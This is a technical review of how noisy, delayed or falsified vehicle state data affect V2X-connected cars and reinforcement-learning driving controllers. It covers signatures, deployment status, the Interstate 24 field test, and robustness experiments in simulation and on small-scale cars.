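In V2X systems, the sender's device digitally signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature against a certificate from a trusted authority. A valid signature proves that a device with a certified key sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. This keeps out anyone without a certificate.

A valid signature does not show that a message's content is correct. If reflected satellite signals cause a car to calculate its position with an error of 20 metres, its device signs the wrong position and every receiver accepts the signature. The same happens if an attacker feeds false satellite signals to an uncompromised car, or if the owner of a certified device manipulates its inputs.

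Signatures also take up radio capacity. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge today's signatures, so engineers are testing replacements. The 2026 simulation of the city intersection tested Falcon-512, whose signatures take up about 666 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for the current method. In the lightest traffic with a clear line of sight, messages arrived about equally often with both methods. The difference was largest at traffic grade C. At grade D and above, fewer than 90% of messages arrived with either method.

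Misbehaviour detection checks the content of messages. A receiver can test whether a reported car moves faster than physically possible, overlaps with another vehicle or appears where the receiver's own radar shows an empty road. It can report suspicious senders to the authority, which can then withdraw their certificates. The trust scores of Ahmad and colleagues use checks of this kind.

Cars that share sensor data can also compare what they detect. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Perception*, this comparison detected 91.5% of the simulated attacks, with false alarms in 3% of cases.

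Small falsifications are the hardest to detect. A false position 50 metres away contradicts the radar, but one that is 1 metre off looks like ordinary satellite error. A check strict enough to catch the smaller error would also reject many genuine positions that only just meet the 1.5-metre requirement. Detection can therefore limit the error to a few metres, but not to 10 centimetres.

### V2X radios in service in late 2026

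All these errors concern vehicles that send messages, and most cars on the road do not. The filter of Xu and colleagues needs data from every vehicle. If 90% of cars had compatible radios, all 16 vehicles in a roundabout would have one only about 19% of the time. If 10% of cars had radios, both cars in an encounter would have one 1% of the time.

**United States.** GPS World expected V2V to become compulsory in new cars from about 2020. In November 2023, NHTSA withdrew its proposal to require V2V, which left the decision to carmakers. The Department of Transportation published a national plan in 2024 that aims for V2X on 20% of the national highway system by 2028. That year, the Federal Communications Commission chose a cellular technology for the V2X band and set a phase-out period of about two years for the older Wi-Fi-based one, DSRC. The March 2026 edition of SAE's onboard standard J2945/1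 still describes a DSRC system.

In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted Wi-Fi-based radios as standard in the Golf since its eighth generation, which went on sale around the end of 2019. That year, EU governments rejected a regulation that would have favoured this technology, so carmakers can still choose between Wi-Fi-based and cellular radios, which cannot receive each other's messages.

China's government reserved a band for cellular V2X in 2018. In July 2024 it selected 20 cities and city groups for pilot projects that connect vehicles with roadside equipment and cloud computing. The roadside equipment does much of the sensing and computing, and it can also provide data on cars that have no radio.

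### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test of a learned speed controller did not need exact positions. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, carmakers and transport agencies, put about 100 cars with automated speed control into morning traffic on Interstate 24 to save fuel by smoothing out stop-and-go waves, the jams that form without an obvious cause. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a central server calculated a target speed for each part of the road and sent it to the cars over the cellular network. The cars did not communicate with each other.

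The server had two sources of data:

| | Commercial traffic data (INRIX) | Reports from the test cars |
|---|---|---|
| New data | every 60 seconds | every second |
| Typical delay | about 3 minutes, sometimes up to 10 | negligible |
| Detail | average over all lanes, for segments of about half a mile | speed, position and lane of one car |

Stop-and-go waves travel backwards along the road at roughly 15 to 20 km/h, so in three minutes a wave moves 750 metres to a kilometre, about one or two segments of the commercial data. The server used a prediction model to correct for the delay and the coarse segments.

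On most of the cars, the learned policy did not have the distance to the car ahead. Jang and colleagues left it out so that the same controller could run on many types of car, since some manufacturers' systems did not provide it. The policy's inputs included the car's own speed, the target speed, whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres, and the current cruise control settings. Its output was a new speed and one of three following gaps, of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds.

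The safety layer was the car's factory adaptive cruise control, which used its own radar to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead and treated the policy's speed only as an upper limit. The software also restricted the speed setting to between 20 and 73 mph, and to at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. A trained driver sat in every car.

This arrangement let a policy use data that were minutes old. A late report could lead to a poorly chosen target speed, which could waste fuel or lengthen the gap. Only keeping the distance to the car ahead needed current data, and that depended on the radar alone. The test does not prove safety in the sense of a barrier function, because nobody published a model of the cruise control with guarantees for every situation.

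The test week also produced failures that simulations with exact data do not include. On Monday, the five cars with the learned controller received only default values from the server, and the cruise control responded late. The software also set the speed to 59 mph when a car had stopped. On Wednesday, some eastbound cars classified themselves as westbound, and the server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all. An early version of the software compared successive satellite positions to determine the direction of travel. This failed in standing traffic because noise made a stationary car appear to move backwards. A later version compared ten recent positions with a map and took a majority vote.

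The early results suggest that the cars smoothed the traffic. Vehicles close behind a test car varied less in speed and used less fuel on average than vehicles further back. Jang and colleagues caution that nobody can know how traffic would have flowed on the same mornings without the test cars, and that comparisons between days are unreliable. A later system on the same road used multi-agent reinforcement learning to set the variable speed limits, so its decisions also affected traffic through drivers' responses.

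Waymo argues that its driverless taxis are safe by comparing their rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers. This comparison includes the effects of any state errors that occurred on those trips, without measuring the errors themselves. It applies only to the cars, software and roads in the statistics, so it would not show that a new filter that accepts much smaller gaps is safe.

### The errors beside a 10-centimetre clearance

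The table compares these errors with the 10-centimetre clearance of the 2026 barrier filter and with the position errors of 3 to 5 metres researchers have used in simulated tests. For late data, the error listed is the distance the car or traffic wave covers during the delay, assuming the software does not correct for it.

| Source of error | Size | Multiple of 10 cm | Compared with 3 to 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
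| Lidar distance, data sheet | 3 cm | 0.3 | much smaller |
| Radar distance, data sheet | 10 to 40 cm | 1 to 4 | much smaller |
| Camera-only detection, average for matched objects | 0.58 m | 6 | smaller |
| V2V position under open sky, required accuracy (68%) | 1.5 m | 15 | smaller |
| Delay of 116 ms between two phones, car at 15 m/s | 1.7 m | 17 | smaller |
| Movement between two European messages | 4 m | 40 | similar |
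| Smartphone position under open sky | 4.9 m | 49 | similar |
| Distances between vehicles from the Interstate 24 cameras | up to 10 m | up to 100 | larger |
| Satellite position between tall buildings | tens of metres | hundreds | much larger |
| Commercial traffic data, three minutes old | 750 m to 1 km | 7,500 to 10,000 | much larger |

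## Tests with noisy, delayed or falsified states

To measure the harm such errors do, an experimenter has to run the same policy with and without them. Few studies of learned driving do this, and many robustness tests change the traffic instead. Li and colleagues, for example, raised the density at a simulated intersection from 20 to 30 vehicles per kilometre and gave the car only difficult left turns. The share of runs that ended in a collision or another violation rose from 4.5% to 7.9%, but the simulator still supplied positions and speeds without noise or delay. The most thorough comparison of different kinds of error used simulated robots in tasks other than driving.

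### Errors chosen to do harm

Liu and colleagues used three simulated robots: a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries. Each step outside the boundaries adds 1 point of cost, and so does each step above a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for following a circle, and each step outside a strip narrower than the circle adds 1 point of cost. Trips last 100 to 300 steps, and the cost limit is 5 points per trip. They trained the policies with PPO-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable penalty.

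Liu and colleagues then kept each trained policy fixed and falsified its observations. Each number in the observation could change by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other two robots. Since the same limit applies to all the numbers, it does not correspond to a distance in metres. A search with access to the policy's networks chose the errors at each step.

In the Car-Run task, the average cost rose from 0.16 to 184 points per trip of 200 steps, and the reward rose from 561 to 625. A faster car earns more reward, so the car probably broke the speed limit for most of the trip. The theorems predict that policies that use their whole budget are fragile. At a cost of 0.16, this policy used only 3% of its budget, but it was still fragile.

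Policies trained with three other constrained methods, including SAC-Lagrangian, had the same problem. When Liu and colleagues attacked them, the cost in Car-Run rose from less than 1 to between 23 and 168. The reward did not always rise with the cost. In Car-Circle, the most harmful errors raised the cost from 1.3 to 89 and cut the reward from 447 to 296, so an operator tracking the reward would have had a warning.

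Deliberately chosen errors in the state data can also make driving policies fail. In the tests of *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), a standard policy without a cost limit completed every simulated run when its data were exact, but such policies did little better than chance with chosen errors of up to 0.07. Under the same errors, a SAC-Lagrangian policy completed 39% of its runs, and a policy trained with the paper's own method to withstand them completed 61%.

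### Random errors of the same size

Liu and colleagues also ran their policies with random errors from the same range. The table gives the average cost per trip, and its last column gives the highest cost under any of four attacks that choose the errors.

| Task | Steps per trip | No errors | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 |
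| Ant-Run | 200 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 |

All six policies stayed within the cost budget of 5 without state errors, but random errors pushed four of them over it. Averaged over the six tasks, the cost was about 2 without errors, 15 with random errors and 99 with errors chosen by an attacker. In these tests, random errors therefore added about a seventh as much cost as the attacks.

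The difference probably has two causes. A random error is on average only half the limit, and it changes direction from step to step, so its effects partly cancel. An attack can use the full limit and push the robot the same way at every step. A constant bias, such as the error from a satellite signal reflected off a building, also pushes one way, though not necessarily the harmful way. Its effect may lie between those of random errors and attacks, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

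The direction in which an error changes the robot's actions matters more than the size of the change. One of the four attacks searches for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most. In Car-Run, this attack cut the reward by 11% and lowered the cost to 0.04, slightly below its level without errors. The changed actions slowed the car, which kept it under the speed limit.

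Fewer studies test driving policies with random noise, and most of those involve a single car. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) describes policies trained on recorded traffic scenes under a cost limit, some with CPO. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the simulated lidar and tested each noise level on 500 scenes. The ordinary constrained policies committed more violations as the noise increased. Policies also trained to predict their own future safety kept their average cost between 0 and about 3.

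*REINS* (2026) reports collision rates for two programs that plan the path of a single car on a simulated motorway. The experimenters scaled the noise to the natural spread of each quantity. For example, if the distances to other cars typically vary by 30 metres, 10% noise means a typical error of 3 metres. In a separate test, they dropped 5% of the data frames.

| Planner | No errors | 2.5% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 5% of frames lost |
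|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINS | 5.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Plan-R1 | 12.8% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

The collision rate rises steadily with the noise, by 44% for REINS and 55% for Plan-R1 at the highest level. This is the clearest evidence here that ordinary errors cause additional crashes. But both planners crash often even with exact data, and neither has a safety proof, so the test can't show whether noise would invalidate one. The test also leaves out hidden vehicles and mix-ups between tracked cars, which are among the most dangerous faults on a real road.

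Noise does not always cause failures. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing via Trajectory Guidance* (2026), a simulated racing car drove more slowly as the noise increased but still completed its laps. It was alone on the track, so it could not collide with another car.

### The price of training with errors

Liu and colleagues also trained policies with errors in their observations, either random errors or errors that an attack chose to raise the reward the most. The table gives the highest average cost of these policies under random errors or any of the four attacks. It also gives the change in reward compared with ordinary training, measured without errors.

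| Task | Highest cost after training with random errors | Change in reward | Highest cost after training with chosen errors | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 183.9 | −1% | 0.04 | −11% |
| Drone-Run | 33.3 | −1% | 6.6 | −35% |
| Ant-Run | 81.0 | −1% | 1.6 | −15% |
| Car-Circle | 103.5 | −4% | 2.2 | −39% |
| Drone-Circle | 32.8 | +3% | 12.3 | −49% |
| Ant-Circle | 54.5 | −25% | 5.7 | −34% |

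Training with random errors in the state usually lowers reward only slightly, and it makes policies safer under random errors. Five of the six policies stayed within budget under such errors after this training, compared with two after ordinary training. In Car-Run, it hardly helped against errors chosen by an attacker, and the cost stayed at 184. Good results in tests with random noise are therefore not evidence that such a policy can withstand attacks.

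Training with chosen errors greatly reduced the worst cost, but the loss of reward varied widely. The policy lost about a tenth of its reward in Car-Run, where it had almost no violations, and between a third and a half in the Circle tasks. The reward drops because a robot that must stay safe under every allowed error has to keep further from the boundary, and in the Circle tasks the most rewarding path lies beyond it.

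Liu and colleagues also trained policies against the attack that maximises the cost. In theory this gives the stronger guarantee, but only one of these six policies stayed within budget under every attack, compared with three of the six in the table. A likely cause is that a policy that seldom breaks the rules gives the attack's critic few violations to learn from.

A method that takes less computation is to penalise a policy during training if a small change in the observation changes its actions a lot. Under the cost-maximising attack, this penalty cut the cost from 184 to 14 in Car-Run but raised it from 39 to 126 in Car-Circle. When Liu and colleagues combined the penalty with their own attacks, some policies earned almost no reward. They explain that these attacks search for observations that lead to fast, rewarding actions. The penalty then forces the policy to respond to these observations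 as it does to the true, less rewarding ones, so it stops exploring.

### Errors of several metres in CARLA

Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues tested CAVs with state errors as large as those of satellite positioning. In their method, Safe-RMM, a learned policy picks a manoeuvre, such as a lane change or one of several throttle levels, and a controller turns it into steering and acceleration.

Safe-RMM adds a second critic that estimates how low the return could fall if errors in the observation misled the policy. Training multiplies this estimate by a weight and adds it to the measure of how much better an action is than average. Suppose that at an intersection, going first is 3 points better than the average action and has a worst-case value of 20, while yielding is 1 point better and has a worst-case value of 60. With a weight of 0.1, going first scores 5 and yielding scores 7, so training favours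 yielding. Unlike the training of Liu and colleagues, this method needs no falsified observations.

The controller plans a short series of steering and acceleration commands, carries out the first part and then plans again. Each plan has to satisfy a barrier condition, which keeps every relevant vehicle outside an ellipse around the car. The ellipse grows in proportion to the car's speed, so the protection is weakest in slow traffic. If it reached 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side at 10 m/s, it would reach only 2 metres ahead and 60 centimetres to the side at 2 m/s, which is less than the size of the car. Zhang and colleagues describe the condition as the robust one, which allows for a bounded error, but their printed optimisation problem refers to the ordinary condition.

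The tests took place in two scenarios. At the intersection, three CAVs meet two human-driven cars that run a red light at about 10 m/s. On the motorway, three CAVs follow three human-driven cars at 7 to 9 m/s, one of which stops and starts unpredictably. Each controller drove 50 episodes under each of four conditions:

- exact data
- random errors of up to 3 metres in position and 3 m/s in speed
- errors of about 3.5 to 5.5 in all vehicles' data during part of an episode
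- errors of the same size in some vehicles' data for the whole episode

As written, the formulas for the larger errors add the same number to the position and the speed. An error of 4.5 m/s is more than half the speed of a car on this motorway. A CAV's data about itself stay exact in all conditions.

Safe-RMM had no collisions under any condition. A version without the second critic (Safe-MM) had none either, so the second critic cannot explain the safety result. The second critic raised the score for speed and progress by about 4% at the intersection, but not on the motorway. Zhang and colleagues suggest that planning for the worst case helps where a small difference in position decides who should go first, and makes a car too cautious elsewhere.

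The other controllers' results tell us more about the effect of errors, because those controllers did collide. At the intersection, an earlier design with an ordinary barrier shield had 3 collisions in 50 episodes with exact data, and 2, 0 and 2 under the three kinds of error. On the motorway, it had 0 with exact data and 2, 1 and 2 with errors. The table gives total collisions across all conditions and scenarios.

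| Controller | Collisions with exact data | Collisions with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy without a shield | 68 in 100 episodes (68%) | 217 in 300 (72%) |
| Learned policy with an ordinary barrier shield | 3 in 100 (3%) | 9 in 300 (3%) |
| Fixed rules with a robust controller, intersection only | 2 in 50 (4%) | 6 in 150 (4%) |
| Safe-MM | 0 in 100 | 0 in 300 |
| Safe-RMM | 0 in 100 | 0 in 300 |

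Errors of several metres made no measurable difference to the ordinary shield's performance, even though its proof assumes exact data. Zhang and colleagues present a case where a falsified position led a car with this shield into a collision, but cars with the shield crashed just as often without errors. The shielded cars drove cautiously, scoring less than half as much as unshielded cars for speed and progress at the intersection, so they may have kept enough distance to absorb the errors. Errors in both directions could also offset each other, because the CAV brakes earlier when another car appears closer than it is.

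The experiment is too small to rule out an effect of the errors. If errors doubled the shield's collision rate from 3% to 6%, the expected number of collisions in 50 episodes would rise only from 1.5 to 3. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 750 episodes with errors and 750 without.

The same caution applies to the zero collision counts. A controller that crashes in 5.8% of episodes has a one-in-twenty chance of completing 50 episodes without a collision. If Safe-RMM's risk was the same under all three kinds of error and in both scenarios, its 300 collision-free episodes with errors put the upper limit of its plausible collision rate at about 1%. That is clearly lower than the rates of the alternatives in the table, but a 1% risk per encounter with a red-light runner would be far too high for a car on the road.

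The fixed-rule method also uses a controller that allows for bounded errors, yet its cars collided in 4% of episodes even with exact data. A robust controller alone was therefore not enough to prevent every collision in this test. The learned policy's choice of manoeuvres probably contributed to its safety too.

### Late and lost messages

In October 2026, Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, tested delay and message loss at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. The main scenario has 90 vehicles, half of them CAVs. Ten times a second, the CAV at the front of each lane decides whether to stop or go, which gives it about 40 chances to revise its decision before it reaches the stop line. The decision has several steps:

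1. The CAV collects the most recent valid message about each vehicle. If a new message is late or lost, it keeps using the old one.
2. A learned policy proposes to stop or go. One of its inputs is a prediction of what each human driver will do, based on that vehicle's recent motion.
3. The CAVs broadcast their proposals with a time stamp.
4. Each CAV ranks the proposals to go by priority, using its own data. It changes its own proposal to "stop" if a higher-ranked vehicle needs the same part of the intersection.
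5. It also stops if a human-driven vehicle is likely to be in the way.

Two CAVs with different data can each rank themselves first and both go. This seldom led to a crash in the main test, where 0.10% of vehicles collided (about four of the 4,050 vehicles in 45 episodes). Without the exchange of proposals, 1.22% did.

Fan and colleagues then delayed the messages about vehicles' states by 30 to 180 milliseconds, or dropped 10 to 50% of them. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, a car covers 2.5 metres in 180 milliseconds. They kept the policy the same and compared each episode with one that had the same traffic and perfect messages. Collisions and the share of vehicles that got through changed little. The average crossing time increased by one to two standard deviations of its normal variation between episodes. Delays and losses in the exchange of proposals had even smaller effects.

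In this simulation, late data made traffic slower rather than more dangerous. The stop line helps because a CAV can wait there safely when its information is uncertain, whereas a car in the middle of a motorway merge has no safe place to wait. The errors are also mild, since every message is correct when a vehicle sends it and the simulation contains no noisy positions, false messages or long outages.

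Fan and colleagues measured the change in collisions in standard deviations, which can hide a substantial increase in a rare event. If the four vehicles in the main test were in two collisions in different episodes, for example, the collision rate would have a standard deviation between episodes of about 0.46 percentage points. If delays then doubled the average rate from 0.10% to 0.20%, the change would be only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

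Sudden manoeuvres by human drivers did far more harm than poor radio links. In one scenario, 70% of the human drivers were aggressive, and every 12 to 22 seconds one of them did something unexpected, such as forcing a lane change or setting off and then braking. In this scenario 8.42% of vehicles collided, compared with 0.10% in equally heavy traffic without such behaviour. Even a CAV with perfectly accurate positions has to predict what other drivers will do, and these manoeuvres made its predictions wrong.

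*Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) describes an add-on that gives a policy an estimate of the present situation instead of the last message. It combines a learned model of how the agents move with a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a current state from imperfect measurements. Policies trained with perfect communication often perform much worse when messages are late or missing. The add-on made them more robust across a range of standard tasks, especially where agents depend heavily on coordination. None of these results come from road traffic.

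### Small cars with delayed messages

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) tested their method, RSR-RSMARL, on physical cars one tenth the size of real ones. They trained the policy in the CARLA simulator with messages that were always one time step old, then transferred it to the small cars without further training. They describe the result as the first hardware demonstration of robust and safe multi-agent reinforcement learning with communication.

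Each car has a lidar, a camera and a motion sensor, and it broadcasts its position, speed, heading and intended action ten times a second. The researchers added delays of up to 0.3 seconds to imitate an imperfect radio link. At the training target speed of 1 m/s, a car travels 30 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, while a full-size car at 15 m/s would travel 4.5 metres.

The barrier shield uses the same kind of rule as the car-following example, a fixed buffer plus a distance that grows with speed. But the training algorithm calculates the safe actions from the delayed state as though it were current, and doesn't allow for how far the other car may have moved since. The formal guarantee therefore still depends on exact data, and any protection against delay has to come from the buffer and the learned policy.

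The cars drove on a three-lane track and a two-lane oval with zero, one or two obstacles. The table gives the number of collisions for each number of obstacles, as well as the range of finishing times. The collision counts were the same on both tracks.

| Version | Collisions with 0, 1 and 2 obstacles | Time on the three-lane track | Time on the oval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield and V2V messages | 0, 0, 0 | 34.2–36.1 s | 47.6–49.7 s |
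| V2V messages, no shield | 1, 2, 3 | 31.8–33.0 s | 41.3–43.1 s |
| Shield, no V2V messages | 0, 1, 1 | 36.7–38.5 s | 54.8–57.1 s |

The cars with both the shield and messages had no collisions and took 7 to 15% longer than the cars without a shield. Removing the messages made the cars slower and led to a few collisions, which fits the finding from CARLA that missing data do harm. The table does not give the number of runs for each entry, so readers cannot estimate a collision rate from it.

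The experiment also does not isolate the effect of delay, which would require the same cars to drive with prompt and with late messages. The best evidence is how often the shield changed the policy's command, which was in 14.2% of steps over all the trials. Typical reasons were a fast approach while a message was late, and a car ahead that had started to brake before any message reported it. In these situations, delay contributed to the dangerous command. The shield intervened in 11.4% of steps with V2V messages and in 18.7% without them, so even late messages were more useful than none.

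The simulations in the same paper are harder to interpret. In 50 episodes, the complete method had no collisions, two versions labelled as lacking a shield had 42 and 45, and a fourth version had 28. The notes under the table describe the fourth version as having a shield and no communication delay. If so, removing the delay caused 28 collisions, which is implausible. A labelling mistake is likely, since one of the other versions has different names in the table and in the notes, so the results don't show how much harm delay does.

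In another simulation, Smith and colleagues added random noise to the data about all vehicles, and a policy without the full set of safety features had 10 collisions in 50 episodes. They give no result for the same policy with exact data. The 42 collisions of the version without a shield are not a suitable baseline, because that comparison would imply that noise made the cars safer.

The method has not yet been tested on full-size vehicles. In the project's final report, *5G-enabled Safe and Robust Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for CAV Coordination*, Miao and Han (2025) plan to refine it and install it on automated electric buses on a University of Connecticut campus.
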